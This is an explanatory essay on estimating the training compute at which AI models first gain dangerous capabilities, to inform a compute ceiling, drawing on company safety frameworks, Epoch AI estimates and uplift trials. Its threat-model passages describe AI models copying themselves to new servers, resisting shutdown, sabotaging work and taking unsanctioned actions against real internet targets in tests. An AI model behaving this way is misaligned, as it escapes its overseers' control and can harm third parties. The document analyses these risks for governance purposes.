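# The first dangerous AI capability to appear: estimating how much training compute it takes

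## What a single training-compute ceiling has to guard against

A training-compute ceiling is a legal or treaty limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model, meant to keep models from acquiring dangerous capabilities. Four such capabilities are help with building biological weapons, cyber offense (breaking into or disabling computer systems), autonomous replication (a model copying itself to new machines and keeping itself running without human help) and automated AI research. Each probably takes a different amount of training computation, and nobody knows any of the amounts well. A general ceiling sets one limit for every model, whatever its purpose, so it has to be below the smallest of these amounts to prevent all four capabilities.

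### Counting the computation

An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model handles its training data well. For a language model, the data are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this process requires. The usual unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. One Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so a week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

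A simple rule of thumb gives the total for a language model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission that happens to share its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, derive it in two steps. Passing one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another four. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

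training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Erben and colleagues report from a detailed count, which includes the extra compute needed for long texts.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed they achieve. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If they ran at 40% of peak (an assumed figure, within the usual range of 20 to 60%), 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 67 days. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods agreed to within a factor of two, even where outsiders had to guess some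 of the inputs. A factor of two matters to a company near the legal limit, but much less to whoever sets the limit, because guesses about where dangerous capabilities begin differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

Some models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the rule should use only the active parameters. Heim and Koessler would leave out post-training, the further training that follows the main run, partly because it has usually added only about 1% to the main run's compute. But they also report that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Practice has also changed since they wrote. Erben and colleagues put the post-training share at about 20% for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in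 which a model learns from rewards, as having grown in importance relative to the main run. For a ceiling, it is safer to count all post-training compute. Even then, the count leaves out the compute a finished model uses while working on a problem, which can also improve its results.

### Why the limit falls on compute

Ideally a law would forbid the dangerous capability itself. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, explains why this is hard. Developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. But anyone who knows the planned number of parameters and tokens can calculate the training compute before training begins, and an inspector who monitors the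 chips can check it without seeing the company's methods.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why discovering a dangerous capability late is so harmful. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while running the finished model takes only a few. The model is also a file, so a government that deleted every copy would have trouble proving it to a rival. Setting the ceiling too high is therefore a mistake that is hard to undo, which is a reason to care about unlikely crossings as well as expected ones.

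Training compute tracks capability only roughly. Erben and colleagues find that it predicts performance averaged over many tasks but is unreliable for any individual task. This is a problem here because a dangerous capability resembles an individual task (or a short chain of them) more than an average. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, picking out models for closer examination. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP works this way, triggering duties without banning anything, whereas the treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include outright prohibitions at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Heim and Koessler's argument seems right for models that can safely exist while someone examines them. It is weaker for a model that is dangerous as soon as it exists, because the examination comes after training.

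Those proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because of different aims and partly because of ignorance. MIRI, which proposes 10²⁴ FLOP, says that nobody knows how many FLOP any notable dangerous capability requires. The estimate therefore has to be expressed as probabilities.

### Crossing points and the first crossing

Any estimate first requires a capability level for each domain, which is a written description of what a model must be able to do to count as dangerous there. A capability's crossing point is the least training compute at which some model reaches that level using the methods available on a stated date.

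Because the crossing point depends on "some model" reaching the level, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If one model reaches the level with 10²⁶ FLOP, the crossing point is no higher than 10²⁶. A failure at 10²⁶ is only weak evidence that the crossing point is higher, because another developer with better data might succeed with the same amount of compute or less.

Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄ for the crossing points of biological weapons help, cyber offense, autonomous replication and automated AI research. The first crossing is the lowest of them:

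M = min(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

The first dangerous capability is the one that needs the least training compute, and a ceiling holds only if it lies below that amount, M. Suppose, for illustration, that the four crossing points are 10²⁵, 10²⁷, 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ FLOP. The average exponent is 27. A ceiling at 10²⁶ FLOP is well below 10²⁷, but it still permits ten times the compute that the first capability needs.

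In practice each crossing point is uncertain, and the natural unit for the uncertainty is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. A forecaster might think a certain crossing point is as likely to lie below 10²⁷ FLOP as above it, which makes 10²⁷ the median of the forecast. If the forecast follows a bell curve on the scale of exponents, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (again an invented figure), the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the crossing point lies below about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This value is the 10% quantile, and the 1% quantile is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These low values make up the lower tail of the distribution, where a crossing is unlikely but would come early.

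The average of the raw FLOP numbers is a bad summary of the same forecast. It is about 1.4 × 10²⁸, fourteen times the median, because a few enormous values dominate the sum. Those values are irrelevant to a ceiling, whose safety depends on the lower tail.

Adding a second capability makes things worse, even if it is no more dangerous than the first. Suppose that each of two capabilities has a 10% chance of appearing below the ceiling. The chance that at least one of them does is

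10% + 10% − (the chance that both do)

The overlap, the chance that both capabilities appear below the ceiling, can range from zero to 10%. If the two always appear below the ceiling together, the overlap is 10% and so is the total. If they never do, the overlap is zero and the total is 20%. If they are independent, the overlap is 10% of 10%, or 1%, and the total is 19%. The total is never lower than the risk from the riskier capability alone, and it is normally higher.

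This directly affects where the ceiling can go. If policymakers accept a 10% chance that a dangerous capability appears below the ceiling, and only one capability with the invented forecast above is possible, they can set the ceiling at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With two independent capabilities that each have this forecast, each can have only about a 5% chance of appearing below the ceiling, so the ceiling drops to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half as high. The median also falls. The lower of the two crossing points has a 75% chance of being below 10²⁷ FLOP, which is the median for each capability alone.

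### Why every crossing point carries a date

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the training compute that developers need to reach a given level of performance. A capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP with 2026 methods will probably take less with 2028 methods, but a ceiling written into law in 2026 stays the same until someone changes it.

A 2024 study of language models by the research group Epoch AI, summarized in Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed fell about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) restates the result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The Epoch study covers only the main training run, and most of its models predate the current emphasis on reasoning.

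Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many different tests on one scale, estimates about sixfold a year. An alternative method in the same paper gives ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. In February 2026 Ho revisited the question in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because companies seldom publish their compute and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend.

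MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate in the range. Its method comes close to the definition of a crossing point. For each capability level, it tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach that level and measures how fast that minimum falls. A weighted average over the levels gives 1.76 orders of magnitude a year. However, the weights are subjective, and Epoch AI warns that fits of this general kind rest on a handful of models and have occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

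The sixtyfold rate may also not apply to a ceiling because it describes catching up with a level that some model has already reached, which can take much less compute than getting there first. One way to catch up with less compute is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But distillation needs a teacher that already has the capability. If a ceiling holds from the start, there is no model above it to serve as the teacher, so the compute needed to reach the capability first should fall more slowly than the compute needed to catch up has fallen.

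The most recent figure, from October 2026, is lower. Tadepalli pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. But half of the weight goes to the cost of running models, which is relevant to Tadepalli's question about automated research but not to a limit on training. Ho's tenfold is the newest direct estimate of what a ceiling depends on, and its interval is more reliable than its central value.

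The choice of rate matters a lot for how long a crossing point would take to fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column below shows this time for each rate, assuming the rate stays constant.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Time from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, half from the cost of running models | 2.5× | 0.4 | 5.0 years |
| Historical estimate, summarized by Ho | 3× | 0.5 | 4.2 years |
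| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 0.8 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, catch-up rate | 60× | 1.8 | 1.1 years |

A single rate may not suit all four crossing points. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer ways of training language models and found that the gains depend heavily on scale. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations it tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8. Extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, that factor reached the thousands. If this pattern holds, the crossing point would fall more slowly for a capability that appears at low compute than for one that appears near the frontier. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this is a long extrapolation, and it provides little evidence about gains from better data.

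Dangerous capabilities get closer as the largest training runs grow and as the compute needed to reach those capabilities falls. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A ceiling stops that growth but not the fall in the compute needed. At Ho's best guess for the rate of that fall, a ceiling set at one-hundredth of the compute now needed for the first dangerous capability would lose its whole margin in two years, even if every developer obeyed it.

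## Defining the four dangerous capabilities so that their crossings can be compared

The first crossing is the lowest of four amounts of compute, and it is useful only if the four capabilities are about equally dangerous. AI companies have defined capability levels for most of these domains, but each company did so to decide when its own models need stronger safeguards. These levels correspond to very different amounts of harm.

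### How the companies word their levels

The table below covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's levels come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026 and was still the newest version listed on its website on December 2. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the cyber levels date from 2025 and are the ones that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared in July 2026. Their biology levels use the 2024 wording quoted in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Both companies have issued new frameworks since.

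| Level | Who acts | Baseline | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons (2026) | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons (2026) | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Potential for harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |
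| Google DeepMind, biology (2024) | A non-expert using known threats | "Other means" | Greater ability to cause severe harm |
| OpenAI, biology (2024) | Anyone with basic training, or an expert working on a new threat | None stated | Creation of the threat |
| Google DeepMind, cyber (2025) | Attackers of any kind | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, cyber, High (2025) | Attackers of any kind | None stated | No harm specified; the model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks |
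| OpenAI, cyber, Critical (2025) | The model, with little or no human help | None stated | No harm specified; the model can attack hardened targets |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (2026) | The model | None stated | Substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, automated research (2026) | The developer | AI progress without much help from AI | Replacement of the research staff, or doubled progress |

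For any given weapon, a skilled attacker needs less from the model than a novice does, so models would reach a level written for experts before one written for novices. Anthropic's level for well-resourced teams comes later than its level for novices only because it also requires a novel weapon.

If each new model is compared with whatever tools people have at the time, it adds less as older models spread, so the crossing point rises even though the danger has not changed. Using a fixed baseline, such as the best models of 2023, avoids this.

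OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's level describes the harm that results. Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's level refer to roughly the same harm, but they point out that a model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's approach is easier to use for estimating a crossing point, because a tester can check whether a model breaks into a hardened network, whereas the resulting harm also depends on how many people attempt such attacks and how well the victims defend themselves.

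For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of AI progress, which they think covers the wording of all three companies. Anthropic's level is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI doubles the rate of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If compute and algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain per year, normal progress is a ninefold gain per year and doubled progress is an 81-fold gain.

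The speed test works badly under a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling stops training compute from growing, leaving only the threefold gain from algorithms. A model that doubles the pace of algorithmic progress would raise this gain to ninefold, which only matches the total from before the ceiling. Anthropic's test would still require 81-fold, because it compares progress with the fastest sustained rate seen without much AI help. So the model could transform research without crossing the level. Replacing the research staff is a better definition for this purpose, because it depends much less on what else is happening in the field.

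### A common bar for harm

Karnofsky's damage threshold is one way to make the levels comparable. A capability belongs on his list if it creates a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. The damage has to remain this high after society responds. AI-assisted fraud might fail the test, for example, because banks would improve their defenses after the first incidents.

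Other thresholds differ greatly from these. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's level for novel weapons refers to events like COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars. If one capability were defined by the legal threshold and the other three by the COVID-19 threshold, the lowest compute estimate among the four would mostly reflect the difference between the thresholds.

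Anterola and colleagues try to put misuse on a single scale of expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this for each type of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences. In their central cyber estimate, a developer would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what they would have after a public release to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would add about $67 billion a year in harm. That figure scales with their estimate of current cybercrime damage, which is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so this uncertainty alone gives a range of about $13 billion to $133 billion. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own guesses.

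Even if the $67 billion figure is right, it may not be comparable with Karnofsky's threshold, because it is an annual total that could consist of many thousands of ransomware attacks, none of them a catastrophe. Whether such a total should count as much as one event of the same size is a value judgment, and the place of cyber offense on the list depends heavily on it.

The method also fails outside cyber offense. Anterola and colleagues find the evidence on biology too thin for a number, and they do not attempt one for AI research, whose harms are indirect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains a possible substitute. It values sabotage by an AI model according to how much it raises the odds of a later catastrophe. If sabotage makes the catastrophe 50% more likely, the sabotage's expected harm is about half that of the original risk. The same arithmetic could apply to automated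 research and autonomous replication, but nobody has reliable figures for it.

Comparable severity is therefore a matter of judgment, probably no finer than an order of magnitude. A reasonable procedure is to fix the harm first, at something like Karnofsky's bar, and then describe the weakest ability in each domain that could plausibly cause it. For the four domains here, that gives roughly the following levels:

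| Domain | Level |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Someone with basic technical training can make and release a known agent that could kill very large numbers of people |
| Cyber offense | The model can plan and carry out attacks on well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Autonomous replication | The model can obtain computers and money, and keep copies of itself running despite organized efforts to stop it |
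| Automated AI research | The model can replace a leading developer's research staff at competitive cost |

The first, second and fourth definitions stay close to wording that companies already use. The third is more improvised, and models would meet a weaker version of it much earlier.

Each level also needs a test. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest evaluations that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could rule it out.

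The test conditions also affect which models reach a level. For their lowest cyber level, Anterola and colleagues use a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which no model completed before 2026. Performance keeps improving as a model uses more tokens, by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million, so whether it reaches the level can depend on its budget. They therefore fix the budget at 100 million tokens per attempt. They also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, and with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough. That is a reasonable trigger for closer scrutiny, but it is too low a bar to compare with replacing a research staff.

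Anterola and colleagues also stress that a model may be acceptable inside a company but unacceptable once anyone can download it. The level used to set a ceiling should assume that anyone can download the model, since a finished model can leak.

### How the choice of bar moves the first crossing

The compute needed for the first crossing can depend on how the biological capability is defined. Suppose that helping a novice make a known biological weapon takes 10²⁶ FLOP, replacing rare experts on a novel one takes 10²⁸, cyber offense and autonomous replication each take 10²⁷, and automated research takes 10²⁸. The first crossing is at 10²⁶ FLOP if we use the known-weapon level, but if we use the novel-weapon level, it rises to 10²⁷ and biology no longer affects it. These figures are invented, but the order of the two biological levels is realistic. In February 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Opus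 4.6 under the protections meant for known weapons while judging that it fell short of the level for novel ones.

Now suppose the biological bar is the high one, but automated research is defined as doing the work of a junior researcher, which takes only 10²⁵ FLOP. The first crossing then falls to 10²⁵, however carefully the other three capabilities are estimated. Anthropic has faced a similar choice. According to its record of changes, in March 2025 it had separate levels for automating entry-level AI research and for dramatically accelerating progress. Its current policy has only the more demanding kind.

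Narrower wording has a similar effect. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its novel-weapon level to focus on replacing scarce human expertise. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this as the main scenario but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help. Removing some of those ways from a definition can only raise its crossing point or leave it unchanged.

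Adding a capability to the list has the opposite effect, because it can lower the first crossing but never raise it. If the first crossing of the original list is M and a fifth capability has crossing point T₅, the new first crossing is min(M, T₅). Karnofsky's list, for instance, includes a large increase in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion. Adding that capability to the example would change nothing if it took 10²⁸ FLOP, but it would become the first crossing if it took 10²⁵. A long list is therefore safe to use only if every capability on it meets the same bar for harm.

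### Which lists leave a domain out

Anthropic's policy has no level for cyber offense. Version 2.2, from May 2025, described a worrying degree of cyber ability, but Anthropic wrote that the exact threshold was "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026, and Anterola and colleagues note that this left the threshold unresolved.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 therefore has no cyber chapter. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, identifies cyber as the main reason for the changes since the previous report. The UK AI Security Institute had run one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, tested without its normal safeguards, took 17 of them. Largely because of this, Anthropic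 raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

Anthropic appears to have omitted cyber offense because it did not consider the danger severe enough. Its February report covers only a few especially important catastrophic risks, a term Anthropic uses for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyber offense is not catastrophic enough on its own, but finds the exclusion odd and thinks a developer has to deal with cyber risk in practice.

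Other lists also include cyber offense. Two of Karnofsky's six capabilities are greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws. Anthropic (2026) named offensive cyber operations as one of four categories of catastrophic risk in a June proposal for legal duties on developers. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

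For a ceiling, it seems better to keep cyber offense on the list with a high bar. Including it doesn't change the estimate of the first crossing if another capability crosses earlier. But if cyber offense crosses at 10²⁶ FLOP and everything else crosses at 10²⁷ or above, leaving it out makes the estimate at least ten times too high.

Autonomous replication is missing from more lists than cyber offense is. Anterola and colleagues cover only cyber, biology and AI research, and Karnofsky has no separate entry for it. Anthropic once had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, but in October 2024 it turned this into a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation. It explained that the abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not justify stronger safeguards. That is a better reason to raise the threshold than to drop the domain. Anthropic still considers a model copying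 itself out and operating independently as one of eight pathways in its misalignment assessment.

Karnofsky leaves out some capabilities because another one would serve as a proxy or an early warning. A proxy can also be used to set a compute ceiling, but only if it has a lower crossing point than the capability it stands in for. If automated AI research stood in for autonomous replication but needed more compute, a ceiling just below the crossing point for research could allow replication.

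### Threats that need several abilities at once

A dangerous capability often combines several abilities, and a model that has only one of them may be harmless. In their cyber model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the required steps, because an attack succeeds only if every step does. If an attacker has alternative ways to complete a step, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw to get in, only one needs to succeed.

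Crossing points follow the same logic. If a threat needs k abilities with crossing points C₁ to Cₖ, it becomes possible only when the last of them arrives:

T = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ)

If a threat has alternative routes, its T is the lowest of their maximums. The first crossing, M, is the lowest T across all the threats. The table gives an example with invented values.

| Threat | Abilities needed, with crossing points in FLOP | Crossing point of the threat |
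|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons help | Explaining published methods (10²⁵); guiding a novice through failed laboratory work (10²⁶) | 10²⁶ |
| Cyber offense | Finding software flaws (10²⁶); running a whole attack unaided (10²⁷) | 10²⁷ |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself to a new server (10²⁵); earning money for more servers (10²⁶); surviving efforts to shut it down (10²⁷) | 10²⁷ |
| Automated AI research | Writing training code (10²⁶); choosing what to investigate (10²⁸) | 10²⁸ |

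The first crossing is in biology, at 10²⁶ FLOP. If an evaluator saw a model copy itself to a new server and recorded this as autonomous replication, the first crossing would appear to be at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times too low. A compute ceiling based on that figure would forbid a large range of models that pose none of the four threats.

The opposite mistake is to require abilities that the attacker already has. If a group includes a trained laboratory worker, it doesn't need AI to guide it through failed experiments, so that ability drops off the list in the first row and the biological crossing point becomes 10²⁵. Whether this crossing should count depends on the baseline, since a trained worker could probably have understood the published methods without AI. The required abilities must therefore follow from the level's definition of who is acting and what they could do without AI.

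Anthropic's August report treats cyber skill mainly as something a misaligned model could use, so it is one of several abilities the threat requires. The threat's crossing point can then be no lower than that of the cyber skill itself. This treatment is right unless cyber offense alone can reach the common bar for harm.

The maximum still places a threat somewhat too early, because a model can have every ability without being able to use them all reliably in sequence. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps after completing the previous ones, it finishes the whole sequence only about 3% of the time. To finish half the time, it needs about 98% per step. When a threat requires a long chain of steps, the crossing point should come from a test of the whole chain if one exists.

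Independence between the abilities a threat requires lowers the risk from that threat. Suppose a threat needs two abilities and each has a 10% chance of appearing below the ceiling. If they always appear below it together, the threat also has a 10% chance of doing so, but if they are independent, the chance is only 1%. Independence between separate threats instead raises the total risk, as in the earlier example with two capabilities.

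## Estimating how much compute biological uplift and cyber offense require

The next step is to find which models have reached the capability level set for each domain and how much compute their developers used. Governments and companies have published a good deal of testing on cyber offense and biological uplift (the extra ability a person gets from a model's help), but very little about compute.

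### Bracketing a crossing point

Suppose testers have checked several models for one capability. Two of those models give a bracket for the crossing point:

upper end = least training compute of any model that has the capability

lower end = most training compute of any model that lacks it, ignoring models above the upper end

The upper end of the estimate is more certain than the lower end because a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Failures by models trained with more compute than the upper end don't affect the estimate, since another model has already succeeded with less.

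Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and the larger Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is one of the clearest cases. The company developed the two models at about the same time, presumably with similar methods. It put Opus 4 under the protections meant for models that can help novices make known weapons, and left Sonnet 4 under its ordinary ones. In its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Sonnet 4 and 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4. If both the classification and the estimates are right, the training compute needed for this capability with the methods of that time lies between those two figures, which differ by a factor of three.

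The compute figures are too rough for that. Epoch AI rates its figures for both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 as speculative, its lowest confidence grade. It thinks Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the low end equals its figure for Sonnet 4. If the Sonnet 4 figure could be too high by about a factor of two, the bracket runs from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Doubt about the test can weaken the estimate more than doubt about the compute. If Opus 4 did not really have the capability, its training compute becomes the lower end of the bracket instead of the upper end, and the new upper end is the compute of the first later model that had it.

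### Missing compute figures and failed tests

Epoch AI's estimates for some widely used models show how thin the compute data are:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
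| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision |
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure, probably above 10²⁵ | Speculative |

Epoch AI calculates training compute directly when the developer has disclosed enough about the model or the hardware. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against training compute using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o3, because their scores also depend on the compute they use while answering.

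Estimates of this kind are partly circular when used to find a crossing point. They rest on the assumption that a better score means more compute, so they tend to hide any developer that reached a high score with unusually little. For example, Inflection's statement about Inflection-2.5 implies about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 10²⁵ it reported for the older Inflection-2. Because the newer model scores better, Epoch AI assumes that it took at least as much compute and lists it at 10²⁵ FLOP. That may well be right, but capability does not rise strictly with compute, and the models that needed less than expected are the ones that matter for a ceiling.

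The list has no models from 2026, and developers have not disclosed how much compute they used to train them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describe the sources of the training data but give no figure for compute. Any figure for these models is therefore an extrapolation. A simple one starts from a 2025 model and applies the growth rate of the largest training runs, about fivefold a year. Starting from Opus 4, this gives about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model released in April 2026 and 1.6 × 10²⁷ for one released in November. Starting from Grok-3, released in February 2025, it gives about 3 × 10²⁷ and 7 × 10²⁷ for the same months.

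These figures could easily be wrong by more than the difference between them, since a new release doesn't necessarily involve a larger training run. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the 5.2 models produce output up to 30% faster than the 5.1 models and cost less to use, which would be surprising if they were much bigger.

A model may fail a test because of poor elicitation, which is the work of getting it to show what it can do. Refusals are one obstacle. Anthropic ran some of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the training that makes it decline harmful requests, and even that version occasionally refused. A tight token budget is another obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare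 models over time, and that results under this limit understate what recent models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and also solved the sixth every time without it.

### Biology: a precaution and a null result

Anthropic first treated a model as able to help novices make known biological weapons, a level it now calls CB-1, when it released Opus 4. It did so as a precaution because it had decided that it could no longer rule the capability out. In its own trial of weapons planning, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, which was below the fivefold gain the company had set as its warning level. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and again with GPT-5 in August, though it said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

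The doubt remains even for more capable models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the benchmark of 0.80. On a separate test of virology knowledge it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. But Anthropic concluded only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 level.

The best evidence from a laboratory is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model the production of a virus. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77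 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other results from the trial favor AI a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all five tasks, they estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have no effect, but it probably doesn't triple the chance of success. Participants seem to have found the models less useful than the benchmarks suggest, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

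The null result is weaker evidence than it appears because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the lower rate they saw in the internet group, their trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of finishing and only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that AI triples the odds of finishing and that it has no effect. A trial like this one would find no significant difference about 27% of the time if AI triples the odds, and about 95% of the time if it has no effect. A null result therefore lowers the probability of a tripling from 50% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95), or about 22%. If the two possibilities are instead a doubling and no effect, the probability of a doubling falls only to about 40%. The actual result is somewhat stronger evidence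 against AI helping, because slightly fewer people finished with it than without it.

The trial also does not match the capability level. Hong and colleagues measured the average effect on novices who had four hours of training in using AI, and they warn against reading the result as a worst-case estimate. A crossing point depends on what a determined person could do with the best model and better tools. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, worked on separate tasks and did not need to obtain materials in secret, so even a large positive effect would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

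If Opus 4 had the capability, as the precautionary classification assumes, its compute is the upper end of the bracket, which runs from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as calculated above. If the trial shows that Opus 4 lacked the capability, its compute is instead the lower end, and the upper end is the compute of the 2026 models, perhaps 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even those models have the capability only by Anthropic's cautious judgment.

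The classification seems the better guide to the lower tail, because it reflects a real possibility that Anthropic could not exclude. Treating it as a demonstrated success would be a mistake, because a company that tightened its safeguards early, as a good company should, would then lower the estimated crossing point without anyone having learned anything new about the model.

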